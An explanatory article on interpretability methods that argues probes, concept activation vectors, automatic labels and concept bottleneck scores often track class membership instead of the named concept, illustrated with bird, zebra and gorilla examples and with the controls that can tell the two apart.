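# When concept explanations restate class structure instead of what a model detects

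## What is a concept explanation, and when does it only restate the class?

A concept explanation attaches a word or phrase, such as "striped" or "curved beak", to some measurable part of a neural network. The word should describe whatever in the input makes that part respond. Researchers use these explanations to inspect image classifiers and language models, and sometimes to correct their mistakes. But concepts rarely occur at random. Curved beaks, for example, are found on certain species of bird, so a part of the network that only recognises the species can be labelled "curved beak" and still do well on the usual tests.

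A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then transforms that list layer by layer until the last list gives the answer. The numbers in the intermediate lists are called activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. If a layer has $d$ neurons, its activations for an input $x$ form a point $h(x)$ in $d$-dimensional space. The number $w \cdot h(x)$ measures how far that point lies along a direction $w$. Researchers began using directions partly because they kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

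A class is the category an input belongs to, such as a species, an object type, a scene type or, for text, its source or kind. A concept is a property that a human can name and check in an input, like a striped belly in a photograph or deceptive intent in a transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units humans have no word for. The narrower sense suits explanations better because an explanation has to name the concept.

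A concept detector is a unit, direction or score that responds to the concept itself, whatever the input's class. A class proxy is named after the concept but responds to the class or classes in which it occurs. For example, if fifteen species have curved beaks, and a "curved beak" score rises for all fifteen because it responds to each species' plumage, the score is a class proxy.

### Where the names come from

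A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of a trained network, without changing the network. For example, a researcher might have a bird classifier and a set of photographs labeled by whether the beak is curved. They run the photographs through the classifier, save the activations at one layer, and fit a simple model, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations. The fitted weights define a direction, and a new photograph's position along it is its "curved beak" score. A concept activation vector is a direction of this kind that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes where possible, because a complex probe may itself compute the property from the activations it receives.

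Automatic labeling starts with a part of the network, and a program then looks for a word to describe it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the usual method: collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they share. A second model then tries to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In early work, GPT-4 wrote labels for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and only 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

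Much of this work has since moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a list $z$ in which only a few entries are nonzero. In one formulation, given by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, training minimises $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $x$ is the original activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the second term pushes entries of $z$ towards zero. The entries are called dictionary features, and they get labels in much the same way as neurons do, such as "Byzantine Empire" or "climate change or global warming". The naming dataset is the collection of inputs that supplies the examples used for labelling. If the photographs that most strongly activate a feature all show curved beaks, "curved beak" is a reasonable guess at its label.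 But if the birds also all belong to the same four species, the photographs alone give no reason to prefer a label that describes the beak over one that describes the species.

Concept bottleneck models use concepts that are named before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network in which $g$ maps the image to scores for the named concepts and $f$ maps those scores to the class, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. The two parts can be trained separately or jointly, and joint training minimises the class error plus a weight $\lambda$ times the concept error. The class prediction depends on the image only through the scores, so a person can overwrite a score and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays, with a model that used ten concepts, such as joint space narrowing, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Replacing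 two of the scores with the recorded readings reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

### What can drive a score called "curved beak"

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, use "curved beak" as their example of a score that may predict well for the wrong reason. The score might depend on the curve of the beak, or on another part of the bird, such as a head pattern that happens to occur with curved beaks in the training photographs. It might depend on the background, since many birds with curved beaks are waders photographed on mudflats. Or it might depend on the species as a whole, through whatever mix of plumage and proportions lets the network tell one bird from another.

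To test how much models rely on the background, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the pairing of species and scenes for the test. An ordinary classifier got 63% of the species wrong. Bottleneck models got 48 to 50% wrong, and about 7% of their concept predictions were wrong, compared with about 3% for models that Koh and colleagues trained and tested on the original photographs. They attribute the bottleneck models' advantage to the fact that several species share each concept, so the concept appears on several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any one of them. That seems right, and it suggests that a concept shared by very few classes benefits much less.

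Most of the bird experiments in this literature use one dataset, CUB-200-2011, and its labels strongly affect what a concept score can learn. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr. Crowdworkers annotated every photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; the group for belly colour alone has 15 choices. These are image-level labels from people who looked at each picture, but they are noisy. Koh and colleagues point out that each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and that one worker might mark a belly as red where another would choose rufous.

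Koh and colleagues therefore gave each species the majority label for each attribute. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked as having black wings, all crow photographs get that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. This processed version became the common one for concept bottleneck models. Its labels are class-level, meaning that every photograph of a species has the same ones. A bird whose beak is hidden behind a branch still gets the beak label of its species, and a female gets the males' plumage labels if the males are in the majority. A model could get every label right by identifying the species and looking up its attributes.

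### Three claims under one name

Someone who reads "curved beak" next to a score may take it in three ways:

- Prediction: one can tell from this activation whether the beak is curved.
- Response: the activation responds to the curve of the beak, so it would change if the beak changed and the rest of the bird stayed the same.
- Use: the model relies on the curve of the beak when it decides on a species.

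Prediction is the easiest claim to establish. It takes labelled photographs and a probe that scores well on ones it was not trained on. But it is a weak claim. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states formally, high accuracy establishes only that some probe $g$ in the family searched agrees with the concept on at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the data. Many other probes may reach the same accuracy along different directions, and the accuracy does not show which of those directions, if any, the model uses.

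Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can predict a property from a network's representations even when the network did not need that property for its task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the encoders for tense on other sentences. For one encoder, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-only training and 82.9% accurate after training on an equal amount of ordinary data, while guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, because the probe reached only about 61% when the same type of encoder started from random vectors. These encoders are small and old, but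 the argument does not depend on their size.

The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, image models that process a picture as a set of patches, trained to count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the patches that show objects, but swapping in activations from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, such swaps changed the answer, although probes could read little of the count there.

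Evidence that a model uses a concept score does not establish what the score responds to. Suppose a bird classifier's "curved beak" score is a class proxy. Turning it down inside the model will probably change the species prediction, because the model loses evidence about species. This shows that the model uses the score, but not whether the score has anything to do with beaks. Common definitions allow this confusion. Barez and colleagues define a feature for a concept as a structure whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to its presence or expression, and they expect interventions on it to shift the behaviour associated with the concept. In a bird classifier, the behaviour associated with curved beaks consists largely of naming species that have them, and a good class proxy would shift that too.

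Researchers report evidence of prediction as if it supported stronger claims, such as that the model uses the concept, partly because they disagree about what it means for a model to "encode" a concept. Barez and colleagues count "P is encoded" among the things a probe can properly establish, while *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reserves "encoded" for information that the model uses. Someone who reads the word in an abstract can't tell which sense is meant. Another reason is an older assumption recorded in the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Many people thought a linear probe revealed features that the original model uses, and worried about unused features only when the probe was more complex.

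The rest of the reason is probably convenience. Testing response requires photographs in which the beak changes but the species does not, and such photographs are rare. Held-out photographs normally show the same species with the same habits and backgrounds as the training photographs, so a class proxy predicts the concept as well on them as it did in training. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that learned spurious correlations.

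### What a wrong name costs

A bird classifier is built to recognise species, so we should expect some direction in its activations to detect a class such as ibis. Naming that direction "ibis" is accurate and possibly useful. The mistake is to name it "curved beak", because that leads people to use the score in ways that only make sense if it tracks the beak.

Whether a concept score reflects the image or only the class clearly matters when someone corrects it. A birdwatcher might see a straight beak in a photograph, notice a high "curved beak" score and set it to zero. Saralajew and colleagues explain that this can misfire because the second half of the model learned how to use the score from the scores it received in training. If those scores followed the species, it treats a zero as evidence against a whole group of species, and the effect on the answer no longer reflects what the birdwatcher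 saw.

Saralajew and colleagues did not run such corrections, but Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) did in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, and found something similar. Most photographs of the black tern in CUB show black underparts and a minority show white, but after the majority vote every black tern is labelled as having black underparts. When Shin and colleagues corrected the score to white for the white-bellied birds, the model could name the wrong species. Correction reduced the error on these birds only when it changed the score to black, which is false. In practice, "black underparts" meant "belongs to a species that mostly has black underparts".

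Shin and colleagues found a related problem with parts that the photograph does not show. A common practice is to set the scores for such parts to zero. They did this on images for which the model had already predicted every concept label correctly, so correcting the concepts should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error rose to more than seven times its starting level. The class-level label still records a black wing when the wing is hidden.

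Failures on new classes are harder to anticipate. Koh and colleagues note that bottleneck models were long most popular where examples were scarce, because shared concepts might carry over to unseen contexts. For example, someone could describe a curlew to a model that has never seen one by its long curved beak and streaked brown back, and hope that the concept scores will identify it. This is reasonable if the scores detect those concepts, but if they are class proxies, the curlew's "curved beak" score depends on which of the 200 training species it resembles. High concept accuracy on those 200 species would not reveal this problem.

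## How well can class membership alone imitate a concept?

If a concept score depends only on an input's class, every zebra gets the same "striped" score, even when only its muzzle is in the frame. The highest accuracy such a score can reach depends only on how the concept and the classes co-occur in the data, so anyone can calculate it before examining a network.

### The class-lookup baseline

Let $p_k$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of class $k$ that shows the concept. The best guess from the class alone is "yes" for every class with $q_k$ above one half and "no" for the rest. This guess is right for a share $\max(q_k, 1-q_k)$ of class $k$, so its overall accuracy is

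$$A = \sum_k p_k \max(q_k,\, 1-q_k).$$

The class-lookup baseline tests how well class membership alone can imitate a concept. For example, a collection might contain equal numbers of photographs of zebras, tigers, horses and lions, in which annotators marked whether each photograph shows stripes.

| Class | Share showing stripes | Answer from lookup | Lookup accuracy | AUC of lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
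| Zebra | 0.98 | yes | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 0.95 | yes | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Horse | 0.02 | no | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.01 | no | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| All four together | 0.49 | | 0.975 | 0.975 |

Always answering "not striped" would be right for 51% of these photographs, and looking up the species in a four-row table would be right for 97.5%. A probe with 96% accuracy on new photographs therefore does slightly worse than the table.

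The last column gives the AUC (area under the curve), which researchers often report because it does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. If zebras and tigers score 1 and horses and lions score 0, the pooled AUC is about 0.975, because about 95% of the possible pairs compare a striped zebra or tiger with a plain horse or lion. Within a single species, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

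One can also measure how much the class leaves open. The leftover uncertainty about the concept is

$$H(\text{concept} \mid \text{class}) = \sum_k p_k\, h(q_k), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

In the example, knowing the species reduces uncertainty about the concept from almost exactly 1 bit to 0.16 bits. When the remaining uncertainty is zero, as it is for CUB's class-level labels, every $q_k$ is 0 or 1, and a perfect concept detector and a perfect class proxy give the same answer for every input. More photographs from the same classes only add cases where they agree.

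Sometimes the uncertainty is zero because the concept cannot vary within a class. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a network that recognises individual gorillas and probed it for the animal's sex. Each gorilla is a class, and its sex is the same in every photograph. The probe reached an AUC of 1.00 on the gorillas in the training set, but a table listing each gorilla's sex would achieve the same score.

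### Why a probe can separate almost any group of classes

A lookup table is given the class, but a probe is given only the activations, so whether the probe can match the table depends on where the classes lie in activation space. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean activation of class $k$, with $K$ classes and $d$ neurons. The means are affinely independent if none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that passes through the others. This requires $K \le d+1$, and when that holds, almost every set of $K$ points is affinely independent.

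If the means are affinely independent, the equations

$$w \cdot \mu_k + b = t_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

have a solution $(w, b)$ for any choice of targets $t_k$. Choose $t_k = 1$ for some classes and $-1$ for the others, in any way at all, and there is a linear probe that puts every class mean on the right side. An individual input of class $k$ lands on the right side too, as long as $w \cdot h(x)$ is within 1 of $w \cdot \mu_k$. So if the classes form tight clusters, the probe gets nearly every input right.

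The same argument applies to properties other than stripes. There are three ways to split the four animals into two pairs, and a probe could fit any of them. Grouping zebras with tigers gives "striped", grouping zebras with horses gives "hoofed", and grouping zebras with lions could pass for "African savanna". A probe can also fit any of the $2^{200}$ yes/no assignments for 200 bird species, most of which match no property that anyone could name.

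When there are more classes than $d+1$, a linear probe can no longer fit every assignment. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many it can fit, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Add the points one at a time. If some boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, then nudging that boundary puts the new point on either side, and one grouping becomes two. Otherwise the grouping only allows one place for the new point. Counting both cases, and allowing the probe an intercept $b$, the number of groupings of $K$ class means that it can separate is

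$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{K-1}{i}.$$

The count includes all $2^K$ groupings when $K \le d+1$, and exactly half of them when $K = 2(d+1)$. For 200 species, 199 neurons are enough for every grouping and 99 neurons are enough for half. With 50 neurons, the share is below one in a billion, but that is still about $10^{48}$ groupings.

Real classes are clusters with some width, which makes them harder to separate. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extends the count to this case. As the clusters shrink, the count approaches the one for their centres. If each cluster instead stretches without limit along $D$ directions, random groupings stop being separable at around $2N/(1+2D)$ classes in $N$ dimensions. Even with $D = 5$, a layer with 768 neurons (the size of the one Nolting and colleagues probed) could separate random groupings of up to about 140 classes.

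The late layers of image classifiers come close to the tight-cluster case. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued training after the training error had nearly reached zero. The last-layer activations of each class shrank towards their mean. The $K$ class means, measured from the overall mean, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. This pattern is called neural collapse. The means approach the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, and these corners are affinely independent.

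A simplex is also completely symmetrical, so any 15 of its 200 corners have the same arrangement as any other 15. In a fully collapsed layer, a probe can therefore separate 15 species with curved beaks from the rest exactly as well as it can separate 15 species chosen at random.

Real networks do not collapse completely. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, to show that collapse on training images need not carry over to test images. Some information also survives when the activations look collapsed. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, trained on the five labels until convergence, and then recovered the original ten classes by clustering the activations. So it is worth looking for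 a concept within classes even in a late layer.

A probe trained to detect stripes may also use class information, such as the species, even when the stripes themselves are easy to read from the activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that the activations split cleanly into a part $z_p$, which changes with the concept, and a part $z_m$, which serves the network's main task, and that $z_p$ alone is enough to predict the concept perfectly. A max-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and logistic regression tends towards the same solution on separable data. If $z_m$ also separates those nearest examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the trained probe does. The proof does not establish how large this weight is.

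### Testing within a class

The easiest control is to report the lookup baseline next to the probe's accuracy. If the probe beats the baseline on new inputs by more than chance would explain, its score contains information that class membership does not. A probe that does worse may still detect the concept, since a noisy stripe detector could also score 96%.

A more direct control is to compute the AUC among zebras only, then among tigers only, and so on. A score that follows only the species gets 0.5 each time, and a good stripe detector gets close to 1. This test cannot exclude some other cue that varies within the class. If most of the unstriped zebra pictures are close-ups of muzzles, a score for "the whole animal is in the frame" would also do well.

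The bigger difficulty is usually the small number of exceptions. In the example, 20 of 1,000 zebra photographs show no stripes. A score unrelated to stripes would get an AUC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of such samples, so an AUC of 0.6 is weak evidence that a score tracks stripes. With 100 photographs and two exceptions, the range is roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which makes the test nearly useless. Pooling results across classes helps, as long as each comparison is between two images of the same class. A thousand photographs of each animal would give 100 exceptions in total.

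Some of these exceptions will also be labeling mistakes. An annotator may overlook faint stripes on a zebra in poor light, or mistake a fence's shadow on a horse for stripes. If 10 of the 20 zebras labeled "unstriped" have stripes, a perfect stripe detector scores only about 0.75 among zebras. The exceptions are worth checking by eye before running the test, and there are rarely too many to check.

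### Random groupings and control tasks

Another control tests whether a probe can detect the concept more easily than an arbitrary set of classes. If 15 of 200 species have curved beaks, one can draw 15 species at random, label them "yes", train the same kind of probe, and repeat this a hundred times. If the "curved beak" probe scores no better than the probes for random groupings, its accuracy is evidence only that the species are separable.

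Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a version of this for language. Part-of-speech probes were reaching very high accuracy, and Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of it came from memorising words. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag for every occurrence of that word. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

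On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising words. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

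Each distinct word in this experiment corresponds to a class, so the same design works for species, as long as all photographs of a species share one random label. Suppose someone instead shuffles the "striped" labels across all the photographs in the animal example. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the photographs, so a probe gets about 50% of them right on new photographs. A score that follows only the species gets 97.5% of the real labels right. Its selectivity is over 45 points, which looks excellent even though the score does not detect stripes. Shuffling across all inputs breaks the link between label and class as well as the link between label and stripes, so the comparison cannot show which one the probe was using.

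A fair comparison keeps the same rates but assigns them to different classes. For example, zebras and lions could get the rates 0.98 and 0.95, and tigers and horses 0.02 and 0.01, with the exceptions picked at random. The class lookup also gets 97.5% on these labels, so the selectivity of the class proxy drops to about zero. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs and don't mention that Hewitt and Liang assigned the labels to words, so someone who followed that description literally would run the wrong control.

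Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, shuffled labels in a third way, within each group. They took activations from each position in a language model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained probes to predict this label. Position acts as the class here, and activations from early positions lead to correct answers more often, so a probe might predict the label from position alone. As a control, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels had a mean AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, and those trained on shuffled labels had 0.552, so position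 explains little of the result.

One could shuffle the stripe labels within each class in the same way, among the zebras, among the tigers and so on. But in that collection, perfect stripe detection would be only about 2.5 points more accurate than the shuffled control, because there are so few exceptions. Mehrafarin and Konstas had much more variation at each position.

Low selectivity does not prove that the concept is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this point about a probe that works by giving the model a prompt. It reports that the probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random word tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. The probe would be the least selective of those compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests pointed the opposite way. The measure assumes that random labels cannot be read from the representation, but they can be if the representation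 encodes word identity. This objection is fair if one wants to know how much a probe has memorised, but someone worried about class proxies needs to know whether the classes can be read from the representation.

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the concept, because classes that share a concept often share other features. If most of the species with curved beaks are long-legged waders, a probe that uses only the legs will separate them from the other species more easily than it would separate 15 random species.

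### Comparing with an untrained network

Researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its accuracy is no evidence that training taught the network the concept. Hewitt and Liang got 96.3% on part-of-speech tags from an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, almost as much as from the trained layers. Such results are to be expected because, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from enough random nonlinear features. In the paper's simulation, two hidden numbers generate each input, and an untrained network about 100 neurons wide was enough for a probe to recover both almost perfectly.

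Comparing a trained model with an untrained one does little to rule out class proxies. A bird classifier learns to separate species, so training makes any score that depends on species easier to read from the model. A "curved beak" score that only follows the species will therefore beat its untrained counterpart.

### Holding out whole classes

A species lookup has no entry for a species missing from its training data. One can therefore check for a lookup by training the probe on some classes and testing it on others, even when the concept never varies within a class. For example, one could train a stripe probe on zebras and horses and test it on tigers and lions. Zebras and horses have much the same shape, so the probe may well learn stripes and work on the new species. If the training classes are zebras and lions instead, hooves separate them just as well as stripes do, and a probe that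 learned hooves would classify horses as striped and tigers as plain. The result can depend on the split, so it makes sense to try every split that the classes allow.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used this average over splits to study monkeys' brains. Their task had eight kinds of trial, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. They point out that if each kind of trial produced a random pattern of activity, a linear decoder with enough neurons could separate all 35 groupings, but it would do no better than chance on kinds of trial left out of its training. In the actual recordings, decoders for several variables did work on left-out kinds of trial. One of these variables was the rule in force, which the monkeys had to infer. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports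 inference in large language models*, ran the same two tests on language models with a text version of the task. They compared four named groupings, such as the rule and the reward, with the other 31.

A probe that succeeds on held-out classes cannot be relying only on a list of the classes it was trained on, but it may be relying on resemblance between those classes and the new ones. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) probed image models for the usual colour of an object, such as yellow for a banana, after turning all the images grey. They used 708 kinds of object and ten colours, and tested each probe on kinds of object absent from its training. With DINOv2, a widely used image model, accuracy was 42 to 48% depending on the model's size, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour.

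The probe could not have been detecting yellow. Visual-CounterFact, an existing dataset, contains recoloured pictures of objects, such as a blue strawberry. When Chen and colleagues turned these pictures grey, a probe for the new colour stayed close to its baseline. Grey images still show texture, material and shape, though, and a grey lemon presumably looks more like other yellow fruit than like a fire engine. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as knowledge about objects, which is reasonable for a score called "usual colour". If the same score had been called "yellow", it would have passed a held-out-class test despite the wrong name. Images in which the colour changes and the object does not, like the recoloured ones, are needed to expose that mistake.

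The gorilla probe is a similar case. Its AUC for sex was still 0.91 on gorillas that were in neither its own training data nor the network's, so it had done more than memorize individuals. But Nolting and colleagues traced which parts of the pictures influenced the probe and found that, for nursing mothers, the infant often did as well. Nursing infants accompany females in any group of gorillas, so testing on held-out individuals cannot remove that cue.

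The strength of this test depends on the number of held-out classes, not the number of photographs of each. Nolting and colleagues also tried a polar bear dataset with over 138,000 images but only 13 bears. Two of the zoos had only females, so a model could infer sex from the enclosure. To address this, they held out a whole zoo and got a peak AUC of 1.0, which they treat as preliminary because the held-out set contained only two bears. With one male and one female, any score that distinguishes the two bears has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

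## Do probes and concept vectors find the concept or what occurs with it?

Someone who finds a "striped" direction in an animal classifier usually also wants to know whether stripes affect the answer "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector and a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to answer this question.

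### From example pictures to a TCAV score

To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", one proceeds as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs. Some of Kim and colleagues' concepts came from only 30 images found with a search engine.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations $h(x)$ at one layer. Its weights, scaled to length one, are the concept vector $v$, which points towards the striped side.
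3. For a photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra output changes when the activations move slightly along $v$. If $f$ is the part of the network that leads from this layer to the zebra output, this rate is $S(x) = \nabla f(h(x)) \cdot v$.
4. Do this for every zebra photograph and report the share with a positive rate:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in \text{zebras} : S(x) > 0\}|}{|\text{zebras}|}.$$

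If the zebra output rises along the vector for 90 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.9. The score counts only whether the output rises, not by how much, so a score of 1 can come from a tiny effect. Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit it, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and check whether the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

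### Where the class gets in

The probe in step 2 can use any difference between the two sets. If most of the striped things are zebras and tigers, and few of the random photographs show either, species separates the sets about as well as stripes do.

A simplified case shows how much of the species ends up in the vector. Let $v$ be the mean activation of the striped photographs minus the mean activation of the others. Suppose also that photographs of species $k$ without visible stripes have mean activation $\mu_k$, and that visible stripes add the same vector $p$ whatever the species. Then

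$$v = p + \sum_k \big[P(k \mid \text{striped}) - P(k \mid \text{not striped})\big]\, \mu_k.$$

For the earlier collection of zebras, tigers, horses and lions, this comes to

$$v \approx p + 0.49\,\mu_{\text{zebra}} + 0.46\,\mu_{\text{tiger}} - 0.47\,\mu_{\text{horse}} - 0.48\,\mu_{\text{lion}}.$$

TCAV then uses the class a second time, when it measures how moving along $v$ changes the zebra output. If the network ignores stripes, moving along $p$ changes none of its outputs, but moving along $v$ still takes the activations towards the zebra mean, which normally raises the zebra output. If the four means are also equally spaced and each output rises steadily towards its own mean, "striped" gets a TCAV score of 1 for zebras and tigers and 0 for horses and lions. A network that relied on stripes could produce the same scores. The significance test does not distinguish the two networks, because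 it replaces the random photographs but keeps the striped ones, so all 500 vectors contain much the same species difference.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem on generated images of coloured and textured shapes. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In a network trained on data where only triangles were red, "red" had a high score too. This network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red. They are probably right, but red guaranteed a triangle in these images, so the network could have given it some weight without making a mistake.

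They also tested a "striped" vector in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one late layer, moving along the vector raised the output for leopards as well as tigers. Leopards have spots, so the vector probably contains something broader than stripes.

The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues' vectors for medical features of skin lesions were 50 to 65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60 to 75% accurate with lesions that experts had marked as lacking the feature. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and show that someone can push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1 by manipulating the vector. Kim and colleagues suggest using related concepts as negatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped".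 This helps to the extent that the dotted and meshed things otherwise resemble the striped ones.

### A probe for a concept that was not there

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested what a probe does when a network does not represent the concept. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of a negation word, such as "nobody" or "never", in the second sentence. Contradictory pairs contain such words more often than other pairs do, so Kumar and colleagues trained the network only on pairs without negation words, so that it could not learn to rely on them. They then froze its weights.

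Next they trained probes to detect negation from the frozen activations, using sets of sentence pairs that differed in one number:

$$\kappa = \text{share of pairs in which contradiction and negation are both present or both absent}.$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ the two labels are unrelated, and at $\kappa = 1$ they always agree. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance, at $\kappa = 0.5$ and rose with $\kappa$, although the network stayed the same. The probe was evidently detecting contradiction, which the network had learned to recognise. A probe that predicts negation exactly when a pair is a contradiction has accuracy $\kappa$, which is the class-lookup baseline for this data.

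The main evidence that the network did not represent negation is the 50% result. RoBERTa's earlier training data certainly included negation words, and its activations may have kept some trace of negation that a linear probe could not find. But Kumar and colleagues saw the same rise with artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length.

They also probed a network that did represent the concept. The probe was about 94.5% accurate at $\kappa = 0.5$, and its accuracy increased with $\kappa$. The increase is unsurprising, since a related clue can correct some of the remaining errors. Their proof covers the less obvious case in which the concept alone already gives perfect accuracy.

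To see how the argument works, give each animal photograph two numbers: the strength of its stripe signal, and a species signal that is $+1$ for zebras and tigers and $-1$ for horses and lions. Suppose the training photographs fall at four points:

| Photograph | Stripe signal | Species signal | Distance from boundary, stripes only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faintly striped zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
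| Horse with a slightly mottled coat | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Horse in a boldly striped blanket | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Zebra with only its muzzle in the frame | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four examples correctly. A max-margin probe uses equal weights because they keep the nearest example further from the boundary. However, it then mislabels a new photograph of a zebra with a stripe signal of $-0.5$. The zebra has no visible stripes, but the probe labels it striped because its species signal outweighs the stripe signal.

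This happens because the exceptions are easy cases. If the training set also included a faintly striped horse, with signals 1 and $-1$, any weight on species would put that horse less than 1 from the boundary. The best probe would then use stripes alone. So a few ambiguous exceptions in the training set may help more than many obvious ones.

Kumar and colleagues suggest testing a probe on the exceptions, such as negations without contradiction. They compare its accuracy there with that of a "clean" probe trained on examples that all have the same class label. The gap between the two accuracies grew with $\kappa$.

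### What a successful probe does establish

In this experiment, the probe could predict negation words from the network's activations when $\kappa$ was high, for sentence pairs like those in the collection. This does not show that the network represents negation, or that the probe would work on text in which negation and contradiction are unrelated.

Sometimes decodability is what one needs to know. A hospital that plans to share a network's activations for its scans may worry that the recipient could work out each patient's sex. Patients would be equally exposed whether the recipient did this from anatomy or from something that merely occurs with sex in that hospital. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, write that methods based on decodability "ask the wrong question". That criticism is fair if the goal is to find out what a network relies on, but too harsh if,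 like the hospital, one needs to know what can be recovered from its activations.

A vector that mixes several things can also reveal what was in its examples. Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

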